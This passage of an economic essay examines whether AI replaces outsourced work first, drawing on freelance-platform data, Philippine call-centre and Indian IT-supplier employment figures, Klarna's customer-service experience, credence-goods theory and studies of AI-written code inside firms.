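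His study is still good evidence that companies that used to rely on freelancers now spend much less on them and adopted AI early, but it is much weaker evidence of how much they saved.

### Did checkable work fall fastest?

The argument from outsourcing predicts that, among tasks AI does about equally well, it will first take over those whose results clients can check. The studies of postings sort work by exposure to AI, not by how easy it is to check, so the table adds a judgement about checking to their findings.

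| Kind of work | Can the client judge it by looking? | Can a program check it? | What happened to demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Usually | Hardly at all | Fell by 20–50% |
| Translation | Only if someone reads both languages | Only in part | Fell by 20–50% |
| Image creation | Yes | Hardly at all | Fell sharply |
| Repetitive coding | Partly, by using the program | Often | Dipped |
| Complex software | Partly | In part | Clients still sought experienced developers |
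| Building chatbots | Partly, by trying them | In part | Held steady or rose |

Freelance writing and image work both fell, which fits the idea that AI replaces work clients can judge by looking at it. Translation is the exception, because many people who buy translations can't read the result. Automatic checking doesn't explain the pattern, since programs can check repetitive code far better than prose, yet the fall in writing is at least as well documented as the fall in coding.

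How much harm a mistake can do may explain the drop in translation work. If an online shop has a machine translate 3,000 product descriptions, a clumsy sentence might lose it a sale or two, so it may not need to check them. The pump maker's Japanese manual is just as hard for the buyer to check, but a wrong instruction in it could injure somebody. The drop could be mostly in product descriptions and similar text, but nobody has published the breakdown.

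Automatic checking seems to matter for what AI can do. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark by OpenAI, AI models attempted more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, for which clients had paid over $1 million in total. Automated tests, which experienced engineers had checked three times, showed whether the code worked. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2 percent of the programming tasks and 44.9 percent of the tasks that only required choosing the best of several technical proposals, as a hiring manager had done.

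Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, but it passed about ten times as large a share of those programming tasks as Manus did of the Remote Labor Index projects later the same year. Some of the difference must come from the jobs themselves, because SWE-Lancer includes minor bug fixes, while the index includes animated films and architectural drawings. Developers had also put much more effort into training models to write code, partly because a program can score it. The standards differed too, since SWE-Lancer's code had to pass tests, whereas a project in the index had to satisfy people comparing it with a professional's work.

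## What has AI done to call centres and software outsourcing in India and the Philippines?

Large suppliers, whose contracts can run for years, do far more outsourced office work than freelance platforms, which handle one project at a time. Many of these suppliers have most of their staff in India or the Philippines, so if AI takes over outsourced tasks first, the effect should appear early in these two countries.

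The Philippine outsourcing industry mostly answers calls and messages from foreign companies' customers. It employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to figures from its trade association, IBPAP, cited by the economist JC Punongbayan in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Contact centres and related back-office work employed 1.68 million of those people. The whole industry accounts for more than 8 percent of the country's economic output, according to the Daily Tribune (2026).

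India's industry is larger than the Philippines' and does more software work. *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), a release from the Indian trade association Nasscom, estimates the industry's revenue at $315 billion for the year to March 2026. IT services, such as writing and running software for clients, account for $149 billion of this, engineering and research for $63 billion, and call centres and back offices for $59 billion. *Nasscom outlook* (Shrikanth G, 2026) reports the association's estimate of 5.95 million workers.

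Both associations want governments and investors to see a healthy industry, so independent counts are a useful check on their claims. Several of those counts seem to contradict the associations.

### Philippine call centres are still hiring, but more slowly

| Year | Contact-centre workers | Added during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.51 million | 130,000 |
| 2024 | 1.62 million | 110,000 |
| 2025 | 1.68 million | 60,000 |
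| 2026 (projected) | 1.73 million | 50,000 |

The 2023 figure comes from the research firm Everest Group. The later ones come from the contact centres' own association, as reported in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026). The two sources may count slightly differently, but the slowdown from 2024 to 2025 appears within the association's figures.

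IBPAP has also lowered its targets for 2028. In 2022 it planned for 2.5 million workers and $59 billion in revenue. In July 2026 it cut this to between 1.85 and 2.14 million workers and between $43.3 and $50.5 billion. Its president, Jack Madrid, blamed AI adoption, changes in what clients buy, and competition from other countries (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). Punongbayan points out that the old target would have required employment to grow by about 9.6 percent a year, so the cut partly corrects an unrealistic plan. He adds that American proposals to discourage offshoring, including the Keep Call Centers in America Act, may already be making clients postpone expansion.

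The table shows the two scenarios from Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) and the revenue per worker calculated from them.

| | 2025 | 2028, slower growth | 2028, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40.3 billion | $43.3 billion | $50.5 billion |
| Workers | 1.89 million | 1.85 million | 2.14 million |
| Revenue per worker | $21,300 | $23,400 | $23,600 |

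In the slower scenario, revenue rises by 7 percent while employment falls by 2 percent. Revenue per worker is almost the same in both scenarios, so they differ mainly in how much work clients buy. Revenue per worker rises by only about 3 percent a year, which ordinary price increases could produce without AI. IBPAP therefore seems to assume that AI will change the work slowly. If revenue per worker rose by 30 percent instead of 10, the industry would need only about 1.56 million people in the slower scenario.

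Revenue is growing faster than employment, though so far not by much. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, reports that revenue grew by 9.2 percent and employment by 8.2 percent in 2023. In 2025 the gap was smaller, with revenue growing by 5 percent and employment by 4.4 percent. It is forecast to widen in 2026, with growth of 5.3 percent in revenue and 3.6 percent in employment.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is creating call-centre jobs. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers* reports his argument that AI makes each call cheaper, so companies serve more customers and buy more calls. Slok notes that Philippine employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025. But six of those years came before ChatGPT, and growth has slowed since 2023, so there is little reason to credit AI with the increase.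 He also points to falling unemployment in India and the Philippines since 2021, but that was a pandemic year, and outsourcing employs too small a share of either workforce to have much effect on the unemployment rate.

Employment can also keep growing while AI removes jobs that would otherwise exist. Sellers reports that the analyst firm Cavell expects the number of human contact-centre agents worldwide to rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, and that it estimates there would be 1.9 million more without automation. On those figures, AI would prevent more than half of the growth that would otherwise occur.

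### Why a global count can fall at the same time

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Revelio compiles its workforce data largely from online professional profiles. Of its 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show lower headcount than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

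Jobs in Philippine contact centres could rise while the global total fell. If the world had 15.3 million agents at the peak, using Cavell's figure as a rough guide to size, a 5.3 percent fall is about 810,000 jobs. If Philippine contact centres added 170,000 over the same period, the rest of the world lost about 980,000, or 7 percent. Revelio found that the decline started in high-income countries, so some of that loss may be American or European work that moved to Manila. But relocation can't explain all of that loss, because a job that moves from Ohio to Manila leaves the global total unchanged.

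The figures are also not directly comparable, because Revelio counts people in call-centre occupations, while the Philippine figure covers a whole sector, which also does back-office work and presumably includes recruiters and accountants. Online profiles may miss many agents in poorer countries.

The Philippines may have lost less call-centre work than places that do more chat support, partly because it specialises in voice calls. In CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026), which Hiru News republished, an outsourcing worker named Ponce says he has heard of job losses mainly in chat support. He also describes an AI assistant that settles clients' problems before they reach a live agent, "leaving us with no tasks to work on".

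These differences don't fully explain the disagreement. Revelio also reports that call-centre employment in middle-income countries tracked other office and administrative work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. The Philippines is a middle-income country, so either it is an exception or one of the two sources has inaccurate counts. The comparison with other office work is still Revelio's best evidence of an AI effect, because a weak economy or a general fall in offshoring should have hurt both groups. But it doesn't rule out causes particular to call centres, such as better self-service websites.

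### How India's suppliers can both shrink and grow

By one measure, hiring at India's largest software suppliers nearly stopped. People Matters' *TCS to Wipro* reports that the top five, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra, together added 17 employees between April and December 2025, compared with 17,764 in the same months of 2024. For the full financial year, IANS's *Top IT firms’ hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000* reports a fall of more than 7,000 employees. *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026) reports that the same five companies then began growing again.

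Other sources cover different groups of workers. A Malayalam-language report in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) uses data from the staffing firm Xpheno on IT and engineering staff at major Indian technology companies. EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026) covers only Infosys.

| Source | Who it covers | Period | Change in employees |
|---|---|---|---|
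| Nasscom | The whole technology industry | Year to March 2026 | +135,000 |
| IANS | The top five suppliers | Year to March 2026 | More than −7,000 |
| People Matters | The top five | April–December 2025 | +17 |
| Das | The top five | April–September 2026 | +16,055 |
| Mathrubhumi | IT and engineering staff at major companies | 2026 | −3% |
| EconoTimes | Infosys | July–September 2026 | +4,480 |
| EconoTimes | Infosys | Year to September 2026 | +551 |

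These are all net figures, the number of people who joined minus the number who left, so a company with a flat headcount may still be hiring many people. About 12.7 percent of the staff in Infosys's IT services business resigned in the year to September 2026. On a workforce of about 330,000, that is roughly 40,000 people, and Infosys must have replaced nearly all of them to end the year with 551 more employees.

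TCS laid off nearly 20,000 people in 2025, which Das gives as the main reason the top five companies' combined headcount grew by just 3,097 between April and September of that year. Comparing that period with 2026 therefore exaggerates the recovery in hiring. Experts told Das that demand still hadn't recovered, even though 60 to 65 percent of the net new employees were recent graduates, the group that many people expect AI to hurt first.

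The industry as a whole grew while its five best-known companies shrank, so other employers in India must have hired about 142,000 more people than they lost. Nasscom says one of the main sources of growth is global capability centres, which are offices in India that foreign companies own and staff themselves. JP Morgan's analysts in the first section work in one. If a bank moves work from TCS to its own office in Bengaluru, TCS needs fewer people and Nasscom's total stays the same, whether or not anyone uses AI. So the top five's headcount is a poor measure of how much work India does for foreign companies, and an even worse measure of how much of that work AI has replaced.

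Revenue also grew faster than employment here, by 6.1 percent compared with 2.3 percent, so revenue per employee rose by just under 4 percent. Prices, exchange rates and a shift towards better-paid engineering work could all have contributed.

### When AI sat beside the agent

The best study of AI in outsourced support is *Generative AI at Work* (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines. The agents gave technical support by chat for a company selling software to small businesses. Starting in late 2020, the company gave them an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow each chat and suggest replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

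The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with agents who were still waiting. The company mostly didn't choose the order at random, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial, but it covers thousands of people doing their ordinary work.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average. An early version of the paper put the average gain at 14 percent, and found a gain of 34 percent among new and low-skilled agents and almost none among the most experienced. Agents who had the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents who worked without it and had more than six months' experience. The researchers think the software learned the best agents' methods from their conversations and passed them on to others. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their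 work fell a little.

A 15 percent gain means the same number of chats takes 13 percent fewer hours. If all 1.68 million Philippine contact-centre workers had gained this much and clients had bought no more service, the sector would have needed about 220,000 fewer people, which is more than three years' growth at the 2025 rate. Employment rose instead, so either clients bought more, as Slok believes, or most call centres have gained much less from AI than this one did.

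The study shows that suppliers' staff can become more productive without the client changing supplier. It doesn't measure how many chats a current system could handle without an agent, because GPT-3 only made suggestions. Companies have since tried having AI handle whole conversations.

### Klarna's partial return to people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna estimated that this was the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that the average time to resolve a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to under two, and that customers came back with the same problem 25 percent less often.

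At Klarna, AI clearly replaced work that the company already outsourced. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said outsourcing companies employed about 3,000 people to serve Klarna's customers. He expected that, in the short term, those companies would move the agents Klarna no longer needed to other clients.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and ended up with lower quality. It began recruiting people to work remotely on flexible hours so that customers could always reach a person. But it kept the assistant, and late in 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before.

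In the first month, Klarna published figures it could count immediately. It took more than a year to say publicly that quality had suffered. A lender that moved its calls with struggling borrowers to AI could more easily make the same mistake of judging the results too early, since it would have to wait for repayments to see how well the calls had worked.

Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna’s Quiet Second Leg* concludes that AI worked in the back office but failed with angry and distressed customers, and that offshore workers gained as a result. Outsource Accelerator promotes outsourcing, so it has a reason to favour that conclusion. The piece also reports that Klarna's own workforce fell from 7,000 to 3,000. Siemiatkowski attributes that fall to AI too, so Klarna is a poor example of AI sparing a company's own staff.

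### How good is the claim that outsourced jobs went first?

*The GenAI Divide*, published in the summer of 2025 by Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, made the broader claim that companies were ending outsourcing contracts while keeping their own employees. Aditya Challapally, who worked on the report, told Axios that the jobs most affected "were already low priority or outsourced".

The researchers reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers at industry conferences. Managers who attend such conferences may not be typical, and people may find it easier to tell an interviewer about dropping a supplier than about dismissing colleagues. The group also develops software to connect AI agents, so it has an interest in showing that agents already save money.

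The savings are hard to interpret. Axios reports that one company saved $8 million a year by spending $8,000 on an AI tool. At the Philippine industry's revenue of about $21,000 per worker, $8 million would pay for around 380 people, so the tool would cost $21 for each person it replaced. The $8,000 can't include the cost of the employees who set the system up and check its work. The company may also have stopped buying something it didn't need.

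Even if all the interviews are accurate, they cover too little spending to show what happened to the industry. If all 52 organisations had each cut $10 million, the top of the report's range, the total would be $520 million, or 1.3 percent of Philippine outsourcing revenue, and some of those contracts were surely in other countries. The claim that outsourced work was cut first can therefore be true of these companies even while Philippine outsourcing added 80,000 jobs.

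### Do customers change supplier, or does the supplier change?

Julien Bek's advice to start-ups depends on customers finding it easy to switch suppliers, but existing suppliers can buy AI too. Shrikanth G reports that about 85 percent of India's 25 largest providers ran platforms for AI agents in 2025, and about 70 percent bought or invested in other companies to gain AI expertise. TCS reported annualised AI revenue of $3.1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026), though suppliers define AI revenue differently.

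The existing supplier also has an advantage in knowledge. The wholesaler in the running example holds its own scans and finished entries, so it could give a start-up most of what it needs. But the supplier's staff may know which customers send duplicate invoices or write dates in an unusual order, and this may not be written down anywhere. A call-centre company may also hold the recordings, notes on past complaints and revised scripts. The client's contract determines whether the client can take these elsewhere, and a client that has disbanded its own department, like the one in Aron and Singh's insurance case, has few people left to explain the work to a newcomer.

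Whether the supplier wants to use AI depends on how the client pays. Suppose the wholesaler's supplier spends $1.00 on each invoice and adds a 20 percent markup, for the usual price of $1.20. With AI, it could process an invoice for $0.05 of computing and $0.10 of labour.

| Per invoice | Without AI | With AI, markup on cost | With AI, agreed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cost | $1.00 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
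| Price to the wholesaler | $1.20 | $0.18 | $0.60 |
| Supplier's profit | $0.20 | $0.03 | $0.45 |

If the supplier charges cost plus a markup, automation wipes out most of its profit, so it has good reason not to automate. A start-up could then win the contract by offering $0.60 per invoice, as Bek expects. If the supplier can negotiate a price per invoice instead, it can charge the same $0.60 and more than double its profit. The wholesaler then pays half as much without switching suppliers, and the supplier needs only a tenth of the labour.

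Tan found that most outsourcing companies still bill for time and materials, which gives Bek's start-ups an opportunity. Ammachchi and Shrikanth G both report a move towards paying for results, which would gradually remove that opportunity.

TCS seems to have kept its contracts with fewer people. In the year to March 2026, it signed contracts worth $40.7 billion and had an operating margin of 25 percent, its highest in four years (TCS, 2026). But when its chief executive announced the layoffs, he attributed them to mismatched skills and denied that AI had made the staff unnecessary. Signed contracts include work that TCS will do over several years, so they show that clients haven't left, but not how much work AI is doing. Zerodha's *Has AI broken the Indian IT model* describes the same pattern across the large suppliers, whose bookings mostly held up while revenue and headcount stopped moving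 together.

Profit margins have held up too. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports 24 percent at TCS and 21 percent at Infosys for July to September 2026. Clients are getting some of the savings through lower prices. In The Week's *Indian IT faces AI reset* (2026), the broker ICICI Direct estimates that AI may reduce revenue from traditional IT services by 2 to 3 percent a year for the next couple of years, which would be a slow loss for suppliers rather than a mass departure of clients.

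AI may not undercut offshore agents by as much as start-ups hope, either. Sellers reports that the research firm Gartner expects resolving a customer's problem with generative AI to cost more than $3 by 2030. At $3, AI would be cheaper than an offshore agent for the lender's twelve-minute call, which costs $4.32, but not for a call half as long, which would cost $2.16.

Ammachchi reports that former employees of TTEC, an American call-centre company, say they lost their jobs in the Philippines because Verizon ended its contract. That account doesn't show whether Verizon moved the calls to AI, another supplier or its own staff. Evidence of how often clients replace a large supplier with an AI start-up would be more useful than headcounts for judging Bek's claim, but nobody seems to have published it.

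### Who loses the work

Whether a start-up takes the contract or the old supplier automates it, the people who stop doing the work are often abroad. American job statistics wouldn't count them, and a client could truthfully report that none of its employees had lost their jobs to AI.

The BPO Employees Solidarity, a Philippine workers' group, says that account closures and restructuring at the outsourcing company TaskUs affected more than 1,000 permanent employees in 2026. The group also alleges that companies have demoted workers and cut their pay, and it threatens a national stoppage (Ayeng, 2026, *BPO employees to halt work if AI threats not resolved*). It blames AI, though accounts can close for other reasons. TaskUs's chief executive has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent, according to Revelio.

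People who lose call-centre jobs can end up earning less even when other office work is growing. Revelio found that only 10.8 percent of former call-centre workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

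Some job losses may also take months to appear in the employment figures. Philippine law lets an employer keep workers on "floating status", employed but without work, for up to six months. Ammachchi reports allegations that TTEC did this to at least 1,500 people. If suppliers still count these workers as employees, the industry's total will include them during that time.

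## Where does outsourcing point to the wrong tasks?

Using outsourcing contracts to predict which tasks AI will take over can lead to two kinds of mistake. Firms outsource some work that is a poor target for AI, and AI takes over a lot of work that no firm ever outsourced. Both mistakes are easier to see outside call centres and software suppliers, because those businesses sell digital work in bulk.

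### Contracts that cut wages

Economists have two explanations for why firms contract out services domestically. A specialist may do the work better, or contracting out may be a cheaper way to get workers. A contract made for the specialist's skill is good evidence that the firm could hand the task over without losing much, but one made to save on labor may show only that the contractor's staff earn less.

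Goldschmidt and Schmieder (2016), in *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing*, studied cleaning, security, catering and logistics in Germany, using social security records of nearly all private-sector workers from 1975 to 2009. Cleaning companies employed about 10 percent of cleaners in 1975 and almost 40 percent in 2008. Over about the same period, the share of large retail establishments with at least one cleaner on staff fell from about 82 to 20 percent.

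To find out how outsourcing affected pay, Goldschmidt and Schmieder looked for groups of at least ten workers who left a larger employer in one year and appeared together the next year at a company in one of these four services. Daimler, for example, moved several of its cafeterias into a separate company in 2005 to cut costs. The researchers found about 1,000 such cases and compared each worker with a similar one in the same industry and occupation whose employer hadn't outsourced the job. Before the outsourcing, the two groups' pay had moved together. Within three years the outsourced workers earned about 10 percent less, and the gap lasted at least ten years, although they worked just as many days.

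When German employers outsourced their cleaners, guards, cooks and drivers, these workers lost the extra pay that came with a generous employer. An employer that paid its other staff 10 percent above the usual rate paid these workers about 8 percent above it, and losing this premium explains the whole fall in their wages. Employers that paid above the market rate or had a collective agreement were also more likely to outsource.

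The work itself changed very little in these cases. Most of Daimler's cafeteria staff kept working in the same places. The contract took them off Daimler's payroll, but that is almost no evidence about whether the cooking could be done away from the kitchen or by a machine.

Firms will outsource work even when the outside workers are much less efficient than their own. Bilal and Lhuillier (2021), in *Outsourcing, Inequality and Aggregate Output*, combined French tax, customs and company records for 1996 to 2007, when firms' spending on outside workers rose from 6 percent of the national wage bill to almost 11 percent. Contractors paid 14 percent less than other firms for comparable workers. By fitting a model to the data, Bilal and Lhuillier estimated that contractors' workers were 50 percent less efficient than in-house ones, which they attributed to the difficulty of communicating with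 and monitoring another company's staff.

A client can still gain from this because hiring is expensive. Suppose a manufacturer pays 100 cleaners €12 an hour and needs ten more. To attract them, it has to raise the wage to €13 for all 110. Its wage bill rises from €1,200 an hour to €1,430, so each extra cleaner costs €23 an hour. A contractor that pays 14 percent less than €12 and needs two hours for every in-house hour spends €20.64 to do the same work. It can add €1 of profit and still charge less than €23. Bilal and Lhuillier conclude that a contractor's main skill is recruiting.

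When cheaper outsourcing led French firms to raise its share of their labour spending by one percentage point, their revenue rose by 9 percent. But a contract can benefit the client even if the contractor is bad at the task and hard to supervise, so these gains don't show that the outsourced tasks were easy to hand over.

Cleaning is a poor target for language models because it is physical. Outsourcing to save on wages is a separate problem, which also affects office work. A company may send its telephone calls to a contractor because its own pay scale is high, and the contract would then be weak evidence that outsiders handle the calls well. AI might still suit those calls, since software would also let the company avoid hiring at that pay scale. Guarding is partly suited to AI because software can watch a bank of cameras, but somebody still has to go and see why a door is open.

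### Advice the buyer has to take on trust

Firms also buy audits, legal opinions and consulting from outside, although they often can't judge them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called such purchases credence goods. The buyer of a credence good may never find out whether she bought what she needed. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast these with search goods such as clothes, which a buyer can judge before paying, and experience goods such as wine, which she can judge after using them.

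Car repair is a standard example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways a garage can cheat. It can do too little, replace an engine that only needed adjusting, or adjust the engine and charge for a new one. A driver whose car runs well afterwards can't tell an honest repair from either of the last two. The paper cites a US Department of Transportation survey that estimated more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

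The same three problems arise in professional work. An auditor can examine too few accounts, a consultant can propose a six-month project when two weeks would be enough, and a law firm can bill for hours nobody worked. Like the merger advice in the earlier section on checking, this work may be partly contractible, but it isn't inspectable.

Several institutions let clients buy expert work without checking it themselves. Dulleck and Kerschbamer list the doctor's oath and the law behind it, warranties, and the separation of doctors from pharmacists, which stops doctors from profiting from the drugs they prescribe. Trade bodies publish standard times for common repairs so that customers can compare them with the bill. Auditors and lawyers have licences, reputations to protect, and insurers who pay if a court finds them negligent. A client that relies on these safeguards can buy opinions for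 twenty years without developing a test it could apply to an AI's.

A legal fee can therefore cover both the work and the risk of a mistake. Suppose a law firm charges $30,000 for an opinion on a merger. There is a 1 percent chance that the opinion is wrong, which would cost the client $1 million, and the firm's insurer would pay for that loss. On average, $10,000 of the fee covers the risk and $20,000 pays for the work. An AI that was right just as often might produce the opinion for $50. A client that used the AI alone would save almost $20,000 on average, but would have nobody to claim from if the opinion was wrong. The law firm could use the same AI, keep the insurance and cut its price. So the contract is good evidence that AI could do the lawyers' work inside the law firm, but poor evidence that a start-up could sell opinions without accepting liability for them.

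AI could also shrink these contracts without taking over the work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a customer who can make her own diagnosis may have no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations. If a company gave a consultant's proposal to an AI system that earned nothing from the project, the company might learn that two weeks was enough and cut most of the contract.

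### Work that was never worth a contract

AI also takes over tasks that firms keep in-house because they are too small, urgent, secret or hard to explain to outsource. One example is the 50 weekly invoices at the shop described in an earlier section. The smallest tasks inside a company are often favours. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's article about how it uses its own models, an employee says work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors", such as helping a colleague get a script running. Nobody would write a brief and agree a price for ten minutes of help, but asking an AI system takes only a sentence or two. The employee says colleagues now ask each other for less.

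Urgent work also leaves no time to arrange a contract. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting after another, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days, and an outside supplier might have needed that long to get permission to log in.

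The cost of explaining a task often matters more than the task itself when a company decides whether to outsource it. Suppose a contractor needs two eight-hour days to learn how a company's billing program works before she can fix a fault in an hour. The company would pay for 17 hours to get one hour of work, so it waits for its own programmer. An AI system can read the program in minutes, which removes much, but not all, of that cost. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* on a test by the company DesignVerse, in which AI agents working on old systems without extra management used the firm's existing code less than 60 percent of the time. DesignVerse has a commercial interest in the problem, but the result is plausible because a company's habits are often not written down. Employees may not want to write them down. Serôdio notes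 that workers hide more of what they know when their employer tells them it will use their data to train AI.

Secrecy protects in-house work from AI only in some cases. Bilal and Lhuillier cite Bostanci's research on how firms weigh the gains from outsourcing against the risk to their trade secrets. A firm that wouldn't show its designs to a supplier may not want to send them to an AI company's servers either. But it can download a published model and run it on its own machines, an option it didn't have with a human supplier.

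### Code that companies write themselves

Blinder gave computer programmers his highest offshorability score, so a ranking of whole occupations pointed to programming. But companies such as Google and Anthropic have their own engineers write their most important code, so a search for outsourced tasks would have missed that code.

AI now writes most of that code. According to Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026), AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code by April, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. At Anthropic, Claude's share of the code that engineers added to the codebase rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. By October it was 90 percent, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing.

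Both companies sell AI for coding, so their engineers probably use it more than most. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly helped with 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

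Much of what AI does for these engineers depends on knowing the company's own systems. Anthropic's survey of its staff found that they used Claude most often to fix errors and learn how the existing code worked. An outside contractor would be slow at both, for the same reason as the programmer with the billing fault.

People still do much of the checking. Google says its engineers approve the AI's code. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer, also based on Claude, reads every proposed change before it goes in. The company estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. Its engineers had missed all of those bugs.

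Other companies are less careful. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe. Forty-seven percent said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written, and only 14 percent reported clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Twenty-six percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey and benefits if reviewing looks like a problem.

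Independent research finds the same problem. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used code, project ticket and calendar records to follow 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Agents that complete whole pieces of work led to 30 percent more lines of code, but the amount of finished work didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12 percent. Reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent back a larger share of the code for changes.

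Reviewing can cancel the gain from AI. In an invented example, a team's senior engineers have 40 hours a week for reviewing, and each code change takes an hour to review, so they can approve 40 changes a week. If AI triples the number of proposed changes but each one takes 90 minutes to review, they can approve only 26, and the rest wait. The team would gain from AI only if its engineers moved from writing to reviewing or accepted changes with less checking.

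Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in the firms' total staff, but for engineers alone the fall could be as large as 13.8 percent. Their data end in March 2026, and models have improved considerably since. So AI now writes much of the firms' in-house code, and the engineers who direct and check it have mostly kept their jobs.

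Software teams unintentionally prepared for AI, without outsourcing, by keeping their code and its history in digital form, writing automatic tests, and having colleagues approve each change. A company prepares work in a similar way when it writes instructions and acceptance tests for a supplier. Work that employees hand to each other in a standard form, with a check at the handover, can therefore be as good a target for AI as outsourced work.

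### What earlier software left behind

Older software has been taking over suppliers' work for decades, so the work they still do by hand may be harder than its name suggests. Suppose the wholesaler's supplier used to enter 1,000 invoices a week, of which 700 had a standard printed layout and 300 were handwritten, damaged or unusual. An AI system that gets 1 percent of the standard invoices wrong and 10 percent of the others would make 37 errors, a rate of 3.7 percent. But if older software already handles 600 of the standard invoices, the AI would make 31 errors on the remaining 400, a rate of 7.75 percent. A start-up that tested its AI only on standard invoices would expect a rate of 1 percent, which is far too low for the work the supplier still does by hand.

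Goldschmidt and Schmieder faced a version of this problem in their study of outsourcing in Germany. Service companies employed a growing share of accountants and telephone operators, but both occupations were shrinking, and new technology may have changed what the remaining workers did. Goldschmidt and Schmieder therefore excluded these occupations and studied cleaning, catering, security and logistics, where the work had stayed much the same. Outsourced bookkeeping may also involve different tasks now than it did in 2005.

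But some offshore work has survived because wages were low, even though it was easy to automate. Suppose a program costing $30,000 would save 2,000 hours of typing a year. At $24 an hour it pays for itself in under eight months, but at $6 an hour abroad it takes two and a half years, and a cautious manager may not buy it. Other work survived because nobody could write down rules for it, which matters less for current AI. In-house tasks have also survived decades of software, so the loss of easy tasks to software weakens the case for starting with outsourced work only if suppliers lost more of them than companies' own offices did. A buyer can find out why a task survived by asking whether anyone has tried to automate it and what went wrong.

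### Counting both kinds of mistake

In a hypothetical economy with 1,000 tasks, firms outsource 200 and AI takes over 100, 40 of which were outsourced. A prediction based on outsourcing alone would wrongly include 160 tasks and miss 60 that AI takes over.

| | AI takes over | AI doesn't take over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| In-house | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

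An outsourced task has a 20 percent chance of going to AI, compared with 7.5 percent for one that firms keep in-house. Someone who picked 200 tasks at random would expect to find 20 that AI takes over, while someone who picked the 200 outsourced tasks would expect to find 40. But the other 160 outsourced tasks would not go to AI, and 60 percent of the tasks that AI does take over would be ones that firms keep in-house.

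Which mistake matters more depends on who is using the evidence. A founder looking for one good market can ignore the 60 tasks she missed, but she could spend years on one of the 160 false leads. For a labour ministry trying to work out whose jobs will change, the missed tasks matter more than the false leads.

The list of outsourced tasks also misses more of the tasks AI takes over as AI improves. If AI took over 500 of the 1,000 tasks, the list would miss at least 300 of them, or 60 percent, because firms outsource only 200.

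To get real figures, researchers would need a sample of tasks from before AI could do them, say from 2021, with a record of whether the firm outsourced each one. They would then need to know whether AI did most of each task a few years later. A sample of 1,000 tasks would be large enough to detect a gap like the one in the example, since sampling error would typically be about three percentage points for the 20 percent figure and about one for the 7.5 percent figure.

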